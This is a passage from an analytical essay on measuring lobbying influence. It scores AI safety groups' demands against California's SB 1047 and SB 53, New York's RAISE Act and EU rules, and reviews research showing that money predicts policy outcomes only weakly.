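The result was 46.1%, on the assumption that the professional bodies caused all the dilution. The paper defends this assumption by arguing that the same parties controlled the government and the parliamentary majority, which leaves few other explanations. But coalition partners can disagree, and ministers may include clauses they expect to give up. Defenders of the status quo can also hide what they want. For example, a company that would prefer no rules may say it supports light ones to seem reasonable.

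Exaggeration distorts INTEREURO's main score less than the Italian paper's argument suggests. Suppose that policy moved from 0 to 60, and that group A wanted 60 but asked for 100 as a bargaining move. Its score is 60 whether the researcher uses its demand or its real wish, because the score equals the distance policy moved as long as the law goes no further than the group really wanted. If A had really wanted 40, its true score would be 20, and using its demand would make it look three times as successful. The plain distance between demand and outcome is wrong in both cases. But because INTEREURO's score depends only on how far policy moved when groups wanted at least as much change as they got, it can't distinguish a radical group from a moderate one in that situation.

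Klüver replies that the Commission can respond only to the positions that groups send it, sincere or not. That is reasonable if the question is whether officials moved towards what groups asked for, but it doesn't establish whether the groups were satisfied. INTEREURO's check against consultation documents has the same limit, since a group that bluffed in its letter probably bluffed in its meetings too.

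### Issues that matter more than others

A group may lose on most issues and still get what it cares about most. Dür gives the example of a group that succeeds on only 20% of issues, but on all those important to it, and so should count as quite influential. A group can also do well on average while losing on what matters most to it. If it gains 80 points on a minor issue and loses 20 on a vital one, its average is 30, but if the vital issue matters nine times as much, the weighted average is −10.

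Some researchers weight their scores by importance, but INTEREURO did not. Bernhagen and colleagues thought officials could plausibly report where a group stood but not how much it cared. They also expected most groups in their data to care a great deal, because the officials had named only prominent participants. These reasons justify unweighted scores better in a study of a thousand positions, where errors partly cancel out, than in a study of one group. Someone who scores a single organisation can find out what it spent its time on and what it told its supporters in advance, and should set the weights before looking at the results.

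### Groups that choose winnable fights

A group that takes part only when it expects to win will have a high average attainment score, like Dahl's chameleon senator, who votes the way he expects the majority to vote. To deal with this, researchers sample decisions instead of asking groups for their record. INTEREURO started from a random sample of Commission proposals and kept mostly those that at least two of five news outlets had mentioned. Mahoney chose advocates at random and asked each about the issue they had worked on most recently, so they could not pick their proudest victory.

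Neither design controls for which policy disputes a group joins, and both miss proposals that were never published. If an industry persuades the Commission to abandon a plan before publishing it, the industry's greatest success is not in the data. Dür and colleagues answer that business often strongly opposed what the Commission did publish, so it can't have controlled the agenda. That is good evidence against complete control, but business could still have stopped the proposals it feared most.

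### What regression can and cannot repair

None of these scores accounts for what the law would have been without the group's lobbying. In the earlier example, A gained 60 points but had no influence if the law would have ended up at 60 anyway. B lost 20 points, but if the law would have reached 70 without B's lobbying, B moved it 10 points in the direction it wanted.

Dür discusses a related problem with "paired comparisons", a method in which researchers check, for every pair of participants, whose position was closer to the final decision. A study of the 1992 UN climate convention using this method found the United States much less influential than the EU and Japan, and only slightly more influential than the oil exporters. Dür suggests that the method understates the influence of participants with extreme positions, because it ignores how far they moved the result.

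Dür and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out luck in any single case, but argue that if luck were all that mattered, success would not vary systematically with the type of group. Klüver makes a similar argument. This reasoning holds for random luck, but luck in Barry's sense can follow a pattern. Dür and colleagues themselves say that citizen groups did well partly because the Commission had its own reasons to want regulation, so these groups could have scored highly on many issues even if their lobbying had changed nothing.

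Researchers usually run a regression next, which estimates how success varies with one factor while holding other measured factors constant. Dür and colleagues included the level of conflict, media attention, each group's technical knowledge, and its distance from the Commission's position. Business still scored about 20 points lower than citizen groups. Groups closer to the Commission's position were more successful, with each additional point of distance associated with a score about 0.84 points lower.

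Regression can also account for the fact that groups on the same issue share one outcome, so 1,043 positions are not 1,043 independent pieces of evidence. INTEREURO's models allow for differences between issues and between proposals. The researchers also reran the analysis without the groups whose ideal point was the reversion point, since those groups could not score above 0, and the findings did not change. With enough issues, researchers can use regression to remove the effects of factors they have measured and to check whether a pattern depends on the formula.

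Controlling for other variables cannot remove the effect of a confounder that nobody measured. INTEREURO's models include how much newspapers wrote about a proposal, but not which side the public supported. Adding public opinion would not settle the matter, because groups may have shaped it. The Austrian Science Fund, which financed the Austrian part of INTEREURO, reports the team's conclusion that citizen groups greatly affected the negotiations on a transatlantic trade agreement by mobilising the public. Holding public opinion constant would remove that influence from the estimate. Holding the Commission's position constant causes the same problem when groups have persuaded the Commission before it publishes a proposal. For this reason, Dür and colleagues left the positions of the Parliament and the member states out of their main models and added them only as a check.

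Ordinary regression also usually treats one side's lobbying as separate from the other side's success, although a gain for one is often a loss for the other. Egerod and Junk estimate how opponents' lobbying changes a group's success using spatial econometrics, which geographers and economists developed to study places that affect their neighbours. This improves the estimate of competition between groups, but they still have to assume that nothing unmeasured drives both the lobbying and the result.

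The number of issues limits all these techniques. Klüver could not use the multilevel models she preferred because she had only 15 issues, and the common rule of thumb is at least 30. Even a well-estimated regression gives an average for a type of group over many decisions, not the influence of one group on one law. The AI safety movement has taken part in only a handful of major decisions, far too few for regression, so its scores would have to be interpreted one law at a time.

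## Scoring AI safety positions against AI laws

California is a good place to try preference attainment on AI safety groups. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047, the strict bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, the milder one that he signed in 2025. Outside groups in California can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they helped draft and promote it. Safety groups sponsored both bills, so their demands are unusually clear. Trade associations also wrote letters against SB 53, so it is possible to score one of them too.

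### What the two bills required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required yearly independent audits, made operators of large computing clusters check who their customers were, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

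After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. SB 53 put several of their recommendations into law. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis written just before the final vote, a developer that has trained a model with 10²⁶ operations and earns more than $500 million a year must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk, and must follow it. It must also publish a transparency report before each new model and send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. Developers below the revenue threshold publish a shorter report.

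SB 53 lacks SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement, ban on risky releases and board. The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, calls it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 in its AI Safety Newsletter article *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The law firm Goodwin likewise calls SB 1047 the "stricter version" in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). But SB 53 goes further on a few points. For example, it lets members of the public report safety incidents, and it gives developers only 24 hours to report one that poses an imminent threat.

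### A scoring matrix

The matrix below compares the two California bills with New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Each provision scores 2 if safety advocates got it, 1 if they partly got it and 0 if they didn't. The scores are illustrative and based on the legal texts, and others could reasonably score some provisions differently.

The matrix also assumes that safety groups wanted the same seven things everywhere. The list comes from SB 1047 because safety groups sponsored that bill. A full study would take each group's demands from what it wrote before each decision.

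| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU general-purpose rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety testing | Got: assess every model before release, s. 22603(b) | Partly: publish the company's own risk assessments | Partly: describe assessments in the safety plan | Got: evaluate the riskiest models, Art. 55 |
| Published safety plan | Got: s. 22603(a)(7) | Got | Got | Partly: documents go mainly to the regulator |
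| Incident reporting | Got: 72 hours, s. 22603(g) | Got: 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent | Got: 72 hours | Got: without undue delay, Art. 55 |
| Independent audits | Got: yearly, s. 22603(e) | Not got | Not got | Partly: the Commission may evaluate models, Art. 92 |
| Whistleblower protection | Got: s. 22607 | Got | Not got | Got: general EU whistleblower law applies, Art. 87 |
| Liability | Partly: only the Attorney General can sue, s. 22606 | Partly: penalties up to $1 million per violation | Partly: penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million | Partly: fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, Art. 101 |
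| Shutdown capability | Got: s. 22603(a)(2) | Not got | Not got | Partly: the Commission may demand a model's withdrawal, Art. 93 |
| **Points out of 14** | **13** | **8** | **6** | **10** |
| Preemption (not scored) | Yields to federal law, s. 22609 | Overrides local rules | Cannot bind other states | Largely replaces national rules |

Preemption has no score because a state cannot override another state's laws, and the fight over it is mostly about federal power. SB 53 overrides city and county rules on frontier developers, according to LegiPlex's bill tracker, *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*. This is a small gain for companies that want uniform rules. The EU's rules matter more for preemption because they leave member states little room to add their own.

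The totals don't show how unevenly safety groups scored on SB 53. They got all 6 possible points on the three provisions that make companies disclose information (published plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection). They got only 1 of 6 on testing, audits and shutdown, which would have let someone check a company's work or required the company to be able to stop a model. A group that thinks secrecy is the main danger would therefore see SB 53 as a near-complete success, while one that thinks companies will knowingly take unacceptable risks would see very little in it.

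New York's law is similar. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53, but New York kept the 72-hour reporting deadline and set up an oversight office in its financial regulator. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement.

The EU rules do better on control and worse on publicity. Their heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, belongs in this category. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. But most of the resulting paperwork goes to the European Commission, not the public. The shutdown row is marked "partly" because the Commission can demand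 a model's withdrawal, but the provider has no duty to build a shutdown mechanism in advance.

A three-point scale is too coarse to capture some of these differences. SB 1047 and SB 53 both get "partly" for liability. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent public danger, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained from scratch, which had to cost more than $100 million to be covered, those ceilings would have been above $10 million and $30 million. SB 53's ceiling is $1 million. SB 1047 would also have let the state seek damages, including punitive damages.

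### Scoring an opponent

The California Senate Rules Committee quotes at length a letter that Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, wrote against an earlier draft of SB 53. The association's objections don't fit the rows of the matrix because that draft already had no audit or shutdown requirements. The fairest way to score the association is to use its own list of objections.

| Objection in the letter | SB 53 as passed | Mark |
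|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" is too vague and includes speculative harms, such as models evading human control | The law kept the category, including loss of control | Not got |
| A threshold of $100 million in computing costs is arbitrary; the law should look at what models can do | The cost threshold went, but computing power and revenue replaced it | Partly |
| Detailed safety plans are a burden, especially for startups | Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a full framework | Partly |
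| Publishing a transparency report for each model exposes business secrets | The reports stayed | Not got |

Chamber of Progress therefore got 2 points out of 8. It could argue that this understates its success, since the final law covers almost no startups. A stricter coder could answer that the association wanted lawmakers to reject the bill, which Newsom signed.

The official analysis lists eight organisations that opposed the bill on 9 September 2025. Chamber of Progress isn't among them, although the same document quotes its letter. The association may have dropped its opposition after the bill changed, or it may not have sent a new letter. A coder who relied on the list would leave the group out of the study, while one who relied on the letter would count it as an opponent that lost.

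SB 53 presents a similar problem. Secure AI Project, one of the bill's three sponsors, wrote a support letter describing a draft that required companies to report incidents to the Attorney General and let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final law, companies report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definition. The law gave safety groups somewhat less than the draft did, but the matrix doesn't show the difference because both versions required incident reports.

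### How the baseline changes the verdict

SB 53 scores 8 points in the matrix, but whether that is a good result depends on what the bill is compared with.

| Baseline | Points | SB 53 compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | +8 |
| Main recommendations of Newsom's experts | 7 | +1 |
| SB 1047 as passed | 13 | −5 |
| All seven demands in full | 14 | −6 |

Safety groups gained 8 points from the reversion point, which was 0 because California had no frontier AI law after the veto. SB 1047 cannot be the reversion point, because it would not have become law if SB 53 had failed. The Center for AI Safety's phrase "weaker sequel" compares SB 53 with what the movement had hoped for a year earlier, which is a reasonable way to measure disappointment but not success.

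Companies that expected a law like SB 1047 got one that was 5 points lighter, so a trade association could truthfully tell its members in 2025 that it had won. Safety groups could too, because they were comparing the law with having no law.

The recommendations of Newsom's experts are the most difficult baseline. AI Safety Newsletter lists their near-term priorities as transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These priorities would earn about 7 points in the matrix, counting transparency about risk assessments as partial testing. Compared with this baseline, SB 53 mainly added penalties. If Newsom would have signed a bill based on the experts' report regardless of its sponsor, safety groups had a lot of what Brian Barry called luck.

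However, Newsom set up the expert group when he vetoed SB 1047. Without that bill, there might have been no group and no 2025 report, so some of the 7 points may be a delayed result of the movement's earlier defeat. The movement's influence on SB 53 could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to the full 8 points, and the matrix alone cannot narrow that range.

"No law" can also mean either the absence of legal requirements or what companies do without them. Secure AI Project told legislators that SB 53's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". If so, the law changed companies' behaviour much less than it changed their legal position. Its practical value lies mostly in the future, because companies can drop voluntary commitments at any time but would have to persuade lawmakers to repeal legal ones. A researcher who scored what companies did,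 instead of what the law requires, would start from a much higher baseline and find a much smaller gain.

The seven demands in the bottom row of the table also fall short of the movement's ideal, because they come from a bill that its sponsors had already trimmed to get it through the legislature. Many people in the movement would also want a government body to approve the most capable models before release, for example. But adding demands that no law meets lowers every score, and there is no natural point at which to stop adding them.

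### Where coders could disagree

Three of SB 53's marks are especially open to dispute.

- **Testing.** SB 53 makes developers publish the results of their risk assessments, which is a strong incentive to carry some out. But the company chooses the tests. A strict coder would give 0 points and a generous one 2.
- **Incident reporting.** Fifteen days is five times as long as SB 1047 allowed, and the two bills define an incident differently. SB 1047 counted any event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through, for example, a model acting on its own or the theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A strict coder would give 1 point.
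- **Whistleblowers.** SB 53 protects "covered employees", which broadly means staff whose job involves managing safety risks. SB 1047 also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. A strict coder would give 1 point here too.

SB 53 gets 5 points with the strictest of these marks and 9 with the most generous. In both cases it scores higher than no law and lower than SB 1047. The choice of baseline therefore matters more than the choice of coder, at least for this law.

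The score also depends on which provisions the matrix includes. It omits the customer checks by computing clusters and the Board of Frontier Models, both of which were in SB 1047 but dropped from SB 53. Adding them would cut SB 53's share of the available points from 57% to 44%. Adding CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster that appears in both bills, would raise it again. Most safety groups probably cared less about CalCompute than about audits, but equal weighting treats the two alike.

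Researchers can reduce these problems by publishing their rules before they score anything, even if a language model does the scoring. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, point out that commercial models' results vary with the prompt and the model, and that users can rarely see the value judgments behind a score. Their tool uses explicit criteria to rate how strongly an AI policy emphasises each of five goals, including safety, national security and civil rights. These ratings don't measure whether a group got what it wanted, since a bill can emphasise safety and contain none of the provisions that safety groups asked for.

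### Bills that failed

A researcher has to decide how to score bills that never become law. SB 1047, for example, scored 13 out of 14 on its text, the movement's best result, but 0 on its outcome, because the veto left California without a frontier AI law.

A less famous example is Utah's HB 286, which Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed for the 2026 session. The bill would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and it would have protected employees who reported problems. The White House told Utah lawmakers it opposed the bill, which then died in the legislature. Safety groups would have gained several points if it had passed, but they got none.

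A researcher who counts only enacted American laws would get an average of 7, from 8 points for SB 53 and 6 for the RAISE Act. Including SB 1047 and HB 286 as zeros cuts the average to 3.5. Treating SB 1047 and SB 53 as two rounds of one campaign that ended with 8 points raises it to 4.7, with HB 286 still counted as zero. Adding Illinois's SB 315, which passed the state legislature in 2026, would reduce the share of failures.

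Leaving out failed bills usually overstates the influence of the side that wants new rules and understates that of its opponents, because most of the opponents' victories are bills that die. Including failed bills doesn't help with the standard formula, which would give 0 both to a company that fought HB 286 and to a safety group that supported it. The simple yes-or-no measure works better here because it would record that the company got what it wanted.

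But safety groups have defensive victories too. A study of enacted laws would miss the defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws, just as it would miss HB 286.

Including every failed bill would also be a mistake, because legislators introduce hundreds of AI bills a year and most die without a serious fight. A sensible rule might be to count each bill that a named list of safety groups publicly supported or opposed and that got at least a committee hearing. The researcher should settle the list before looking at the results, because it is easy to remember the bills that a group nearly got passed and forget the ones that made no progress.

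### What studies of AI consultations have measured

The matrix is based on a few letters about one state's bills. Governments also collect large numbers of submissions on AI policy, and researchers have begun to analyse them. So far these studies show more about what groups want and how they argue than about whether they succeed.

The European Commission ran a consultation on AI between February and June 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. It received 1,216 responses, 505 of which came from identifiable organisations in the EU. The Commission asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, the importance of several mandatory requirements, such as human oversight, record-keeping and clear rules on liability and safety. Businesses averaged about 4.2, academic institutions 4.5 and NGOs 4.7. Any difference in hostility to mandatory rules between technology companies and other businesses was too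 small to distinguish from chance.

Business and NGO ratings do differ, but both are close to the top of the scale, which makes them a poor starting point for measuring preference attainment. If nearly everyone calls human oversight important, then nearly everyone counts as having got what they wanted from the human oversight rules in the final Act. Respondents disagreed about the details. In the same consultation, a European technology trade association warned that strict liability would discourage innovation, and an organisation working with undocumented migrants wanted outside bodies to check compliance.

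The 2020 responses are even less useful for the general-purpose rules in the matrix. They predate ChatGPT by more than two years, and the Commission's original proposal in 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Safety groups' positions on those rules have to come from later documents.

*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, uses the longer position papers that organisations attached to their 2020 responses. Lake kept 326 of 440 papers and wrote rules that sorted sentences into themes, such as innovation, fundamental rights and regulatory design. About 9% of the sentences in an average paper matched a rule. He then grouped organisations with similar emphases into six clusters, and compared each cluster's mix of themes with the Commission's 2020 White Paper and with the Act adopted in 2024.

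Between the two documents, similarity fell least for the clusters that wrote mostly about oversight, standards and administrative responsibility, and most for the innovation and industry clusters. The rights cluster was in between. Lake's explanation is that a demand survives if a drafter can turn it into a duty, a procedure or a job for a regulator, while a broad ethical or economic vision tends to disappear. He says that similarity does not prove influence.

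The idea is plausible, and it suggests why a small movement with lawyers and engineers might do well. "Developers must report incidents within 72 hours" is much easier to put into a statute than "AI should benefit humanity". But the evidence for it is weak, partly because any law contains more language about procedures and regulators than a White Paper does. Papers full of such language would come to look more like the final text even if no official had read them. The method also measures an organisation's topics more than its positions. Two groups that discuss certification at length can look alike even if one wants it compulsory and the other wants it voluntary.

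Lake also reports changes in similarity, which can mislead if the clusters had different levels of similarity at the start. The White Paper emphasized innovation and competitiveness, so the clusters that shared this emphasis had more similarity to lose. Lake says the pattern was already visible in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but compared only the White Paper and the final Act. Scoring individual demands, as in the matrix, avoids most of these problems but takes far more work.

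The largest American study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examines the evidence that commenters cite instead of what they demand. It covers public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. US agencies generally have to invite such comments before they issue a rule, and must consider them. The researchers collected 13,698 comments, then removed short ones, most of which came from individuals, and near-identical copies from mass campaigns. They used language models to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments and checked the output against 101 documents annotated by hand.

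The study examined whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, which legal scholars call information capture. Comments from businesses cited fewer sources than those from other organisations. At equal length, civil society groups cited about 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, universities 2.4 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

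Self-citation was widespread but concentrated in a few organisations. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 accounted for 55% of all citations to an organisation's own work, and 13 of them were civil society groups. Tran and colleagues conclude that the risk of information capture comes more from a small set of organisations that repeatedly cite their own work than from industry as a whole. Critics who accuse the AI safety movement of funding the research it then cites to officials could use the same measure to test their claim. The study's results cannot settle the question because it groups safety organisations with all other civil society organisations.

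The researchers call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning that they widen the range of options officials consider. The data don't really support the label, because a long and varied list of sources can still point to one conclusion, and the study did not examine what commenters used their citations to argue. The finding that businesses cite less is firmer, but it may matter little if companies make their case in private meetings.

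Tran and colleagues also say they cannot test influence, because many of the proposals have not led to a regulation. A partial test may already be possible, because they included only proposals that had produced some government response, such as guidance, a white paper or a report. A researcher could compare what commenters asked for with what those documents recommend, but would need to look for changes in substance. They cite a 2026 study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency that discusses a safety group's comment in detail may only be protecting its decision from a lawsuit.

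## Why resources predict policy outcomes weakly

Five political scientists tested whether money buys policy in American lobbying in general, and found hardly any relationship between an organisation's resources and its success. Critics and defenders of the AI safety movement both tend to assume that money does buy policy.

### A random sample of lobbying

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues wanted to study ordinary lobbying, because journalists and scholars usually pick famous cases. They drew organisations at random from the reports that lobbyists must file with Congress, with the most active organisations most likely to be chosen. They asked a lobbyist at each one to name the most recent federal issue that had crossed their desk, which produced 98 issues, from trade relations with China to the sale of bear organs. Between 1999 and 2002 they interviewed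 315 lobbyists and officials about these issues.

They then listed everyone who had played a prominent part and sorted them into 214 sides. About 1,250 of the 2,221 names were organisations, and the rest were government officials working for a particular outcome. The researchers followed each issue for four years, through two Congresses, and scored each side's success from 0 to 2, on the scale used above for the California bills. A side that wanted no change got 2 points if nothing changed, so this score, unlike INTEREURO's, counts killing a bill as a success.

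The same team reported early results in a conference paper, *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), which correlated organisations' resources with their success. The resources included campaign contributions, lobbying spending, former officials on the payroll, assets and members. All the correlations fell between −0.09 and 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that success rises exactly in step with resources. Even the strongest accounted for less than 1% of the variation in success. Organisations with more members did slightly worse. Rich companies did slightly better, but so did companies in general.

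Organisations rarely lobby alone, so Leech and colleagues also added up the resources on each side and checked how often the better-resourced side won. The intervals in the last column, calculated from the percentages and the numbers of issues, show the range of true rates that the data can't rule out at the 95% level.

| Resource | Issues | Side with more of it won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
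| Mid-level government allies, such as committee chairs | 55 | 56% | 43–69% |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 40 | 55% | 40–70% |
| Finances of associations | 64 | 55% | 43–67% |
| Members | 64 | 53% | 41–65% |
| Lobbying spending | 64 | 52% | 40–64% |
| Finances of businesses | 37 | 48% | 32–64% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% | 35–59% |
| High-level government allies, such as the White House | 31 | 45% | 27–63% |

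Leech and colleagues argue that if money bought influence, the richer side should win 80% of the time, or at least 60%. Their data clearly rule out 80%, but seven of the eight confidence intervals include 60%, and the eighth, for campaign contributions, only just excludes it. If the side that spent more on lobbying won 60% of the time, a study of 64 issues would have only about a one in three chance of distinguishing this from a coin toss. Raising that chance to four in five would take about 190 issues. The study is therefore good evidence that money doesn't dominate, but it could easily have missed a modest advantage.

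### Most campaigns for change fail

A side's budget mattered far less than whether it wanted to change policy or keep it. Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, and on 58 it was still unchanged after four. Campaigns for change probably failed even more often than these figures imply, because on 22 issues several sides wanted different changes and worked against each other.

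The tendency of political systems to leave existing policy in place is called status-quo bias. Baumgartner and colleagues trace it to several causes. A bill has to get past committee chairs, party leaders and both houses of Congress, and opponents need to stop it only once. The officials who control the agenda often helped write the existing policy. Opponents can also raise doubts about cost or unintended consequences, which is easier than proving that a new policy will work.

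A strong campaign does not guarantee a change in policy. In 1999, telephone companies and nearly 100 allied groups began a campaign to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone bills. They had money, public sympathy, a former White House lawyer as a lobbyist and no organised opposition. The repeal passed the House in 2000 with only two votes against. Senate leaders then gave other business priority, and a last-minute attempt to attach the repeal to a spending bill failed. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that would have paid for the repeal was gone.

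Baumgartner and colleagues modeled sides defending the status quo separately from sides seeking to change it, to isolate the effect of resources. They measured each side's resources relative to its opponents' and held other factors constant, such as whether the president's administration took a position. The table shows the estimated chance of success after two years. "Few" and "many" resources mean the 20th and 80th percentiles.

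| Side | Condition | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Defends the status quo | Few resources | 76% |
| Defends the status quo | Many resources | 94% |
| Wants change | Few resources | 17% |
| Wants change | Many resources | 32% |
| Defends the status quo | Administration not pushing for change | 88% |
| Defends the status quo | Administration pushing for change | 29% |
| Wants change | Administration not defending the status quo | 24% |
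| Wants change | Administration defending the status quo | 6% |

Baumgartner and colleagues call the effect of resources modest. That description fits defenders, who usually win anyway, better than challengers, whose chance of winning nearly doubles with more resources. If the estimate is causal, a well-resourced challenger has an M of 0.15 on Dahl's scale, which most advocacy groups would consider a great success. However, poor defenders still win far more often than rich challengers. After four years, challengers with more resources were no longer more likely to win than those with fewer, and the advantage of richer defenders had roughly halved.

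The administration's position made the largest difference. Policy changed significantly within two years on seven of the 12 issues where the administration pushed for change, but on only one of the 18 where it defended the status quo. Some of this is not influence in the sense used for interest groups, because a president can decide some matters alone. When Congress dropped a provision on generic AIDS drugs for Africa, for example, President Clinton adopted it by executive order. Presidents may also avoid fights they expect to lose.

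The AI safety movement is a challenger when it asks Congress for a frontier AI law and a defender when it tries to stop Congress from overriding state laws. President Trump's administration opposes it both times. In the models, a challenger opposed by an administration succeeds 6% of the time within two years, and a defender opposed by one succeeds 29% of the time. These figures come from a small number of issues around 2000 and are not forecasts for the FRONTIER Act. They suggest that the failure of a federal frontier AI bill would be weak evidence that the movement lacks influence, and that keeping state laws alive against the administration's wishes is more unusual than most successful defences. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have also made safety groups defenders in two states, where companies that want repeal now have to overcome the inertia that used to protect them.

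### Why money might matter without showing up

Baumgartner and colleagues think money can be useful, and they offer several reasons why it might still have little visible relationship with success. Some of these reasons can explain more of the data than others.

Existing policy already reflects past power. In student lending, for example, banks are better organised than students, so for decades the law let banks lend the money and collect fees while the government guaranteed repayment. A study of new proposals would miss this advantage because it is already part of the status quo, and the next change could favour either side.

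This explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not test it because they had no measure of how far existing policy favoured the rich on each issue. If the status quo were mostly the product of past victories by wealthy groups, its defenders might be expected to have more resources than its challengers. But challengers had a large resource advantage on 12 issues and defenders on only seven. This does not refute the explanation, because a group that expects to win has little reason to spend. However, the explanation fits frontier AI poorly. Leech and colleagues say that policy disputes almost always have a long history, usually with an established federal programme behind them, and frontier AI had neither when ChatGPT appeared. The absence of rules was due more to the technology's novelty than to decades of lobbying. Past spending may therefore explain less about AI policy than about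 banking policy, and current spending could explain more.

**Sides mix rich and poor groups.** A large company and a small charity that want the same policy win or lose together. Pharmaceutical companies and AIDS activists, who usually fight over drug prices, together asked Congress to fund AIDS drugs for people without adequate insurance. Each company paid $5,000 towards the campaign and each activist group $500. Across all the issues, the correlation between an organisation's resources and those of its allies ranged from 0.05 to 0.31, depending on the resource.

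Such alliances weaken the correlations for individual organisations, but they can't explain the results for whole sides. Adding up a side's resources removes the problem, and the correlation between a side's total resources and its success was still only 0.08. Money can also create mixed alliances. The phone companies paid for the entire campaign against the phone tax and recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to "put a human face on this", as a member of the coalition said. The groups sincerely wanted the tax gone, but the companies' money had brought them into the campaign.

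When one side of a policy dispute gathers resources, its opponents usually do the same. The two sides' resources had a correlation of 0.44 on contested issues where policy stayed the same and 0.40 on those where it changed. In the fight over AIDS drugs for Africa, the main drug industry association faced ACT UP, an activist group that said it had no paid staff. But ACT UP had many allies and the association had few, so the two sides were much closer in resources than the two organisations were. Leech and colleagues also cite Mark Smith's finding that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was largely unable to get what it wanted. The issues that unite all of business tend to unite trade unions, consumer groups and environmentalists against it.

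Groups also spend most when they expect a hard fight, which is Lowery's paradox of lobbying. In economists' terms, spending is endogenous, meaning that the policy outcome being studied partly determines it. Heavy spending therefore goes with poor prospects, just as people who see doctors often are less healthy than people who don't.

A little algebra shows how much of the effect matching can hide. Suppose that each unit of a side's own resources raises its score by b, and each unit of its opponents' resources lowers the score by b. Suppose also that opponents add 0.44 units for every unit the side adds, which is what the observed correlation implies if both sides' resources vary by about the same amount. A researcher who looks only at the side's own resources will then measure

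b − 0.44b = 0.56b

Matching of this degree would therefore hide a little less than half of the effect. The correlations must be weak mostly for other reasons, such as groups spending most where they are in trouble.

The few lopsided contests are a more direct test. One side had a much larger advantage than usual (more than one standard deviation on the researchers' resource index) on only 19 of the 98 issues. Challengers with a large advantage got some change on five of 12 issues (42%), about the same rate as on the 61 other contested issues, where policy changed on 26 (43%). Defenders with a large advantage kept the status quo on six of seven issues. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the wealthy side tends to win when resources are unbalanced, but only the defenders fit that pattern here. Large resources may therefore be more useful for blocking a law than for passing one, although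 with so few cases a couple of different outcomes would change the picture.

Officials can deal with only a small share of the proposals they receive, and more than 40% of sides complained that nobody was interested in their proposals. Money helps a little, since issues with richer sides tended to get more attention (a correlation of 0.25). But attention did not reliably lead to policy change. An issue's prominence had a correlation of only 0.11 with change after four years.

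Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy change to friction. Policy stays still until enough pressure builds up, and then it moves a long way. Of the 40 issues on which policy changed within four years, 27 saw significant change and 13 saw modest change. Officials watch one another for signs that a proposal is gaining support, and many join at once when they think it will pass. A group can therefore work for years without any result and then win a great deal. Supporters of hearing tests for newborns, for example, pressed Congress for a decade before it funded a small programme. A researcher who compares this year's spending with this year's laws will usually miss a connection that takes years to appear.

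### What the sample leaves out

The measure of lobbying spending is crude because it covers everything an organisation spent on federal lobbying in six months, on all issues. A company that spent $1 million across ten issues counts as having spent $1 million on each, even if it sent only one letter about some of them. Random errors of this kind usually push correlations towards zero. The roughly 1,250 organisations, like INTEREURO's 1,043 positions, are also not independent pieces of evidence.

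The sample contains only issues that someone was already lobbying on, so it leaves out those that never came up. Baumgartner and colleagues compared their issues with the problems the public told pollsters were most important and found little overlap. Hardly any of the sampled issues concerned poverty or the minimum wage. The organisations that named the issues for the study were richer than the others that worked on them. Money may therefore affect which issues Congress considers more than what it decides about them.

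Four years is also a short time to observe policy change. According to a review published by the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, change on 40% of issues is not a low rate, and it might have passed 50% if the researchers had watched for longer. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the 98 issues and ask whether the original winners are still winning and whether business has gained on citizen groups. The abstract of their conference paper doesn't give the answers.

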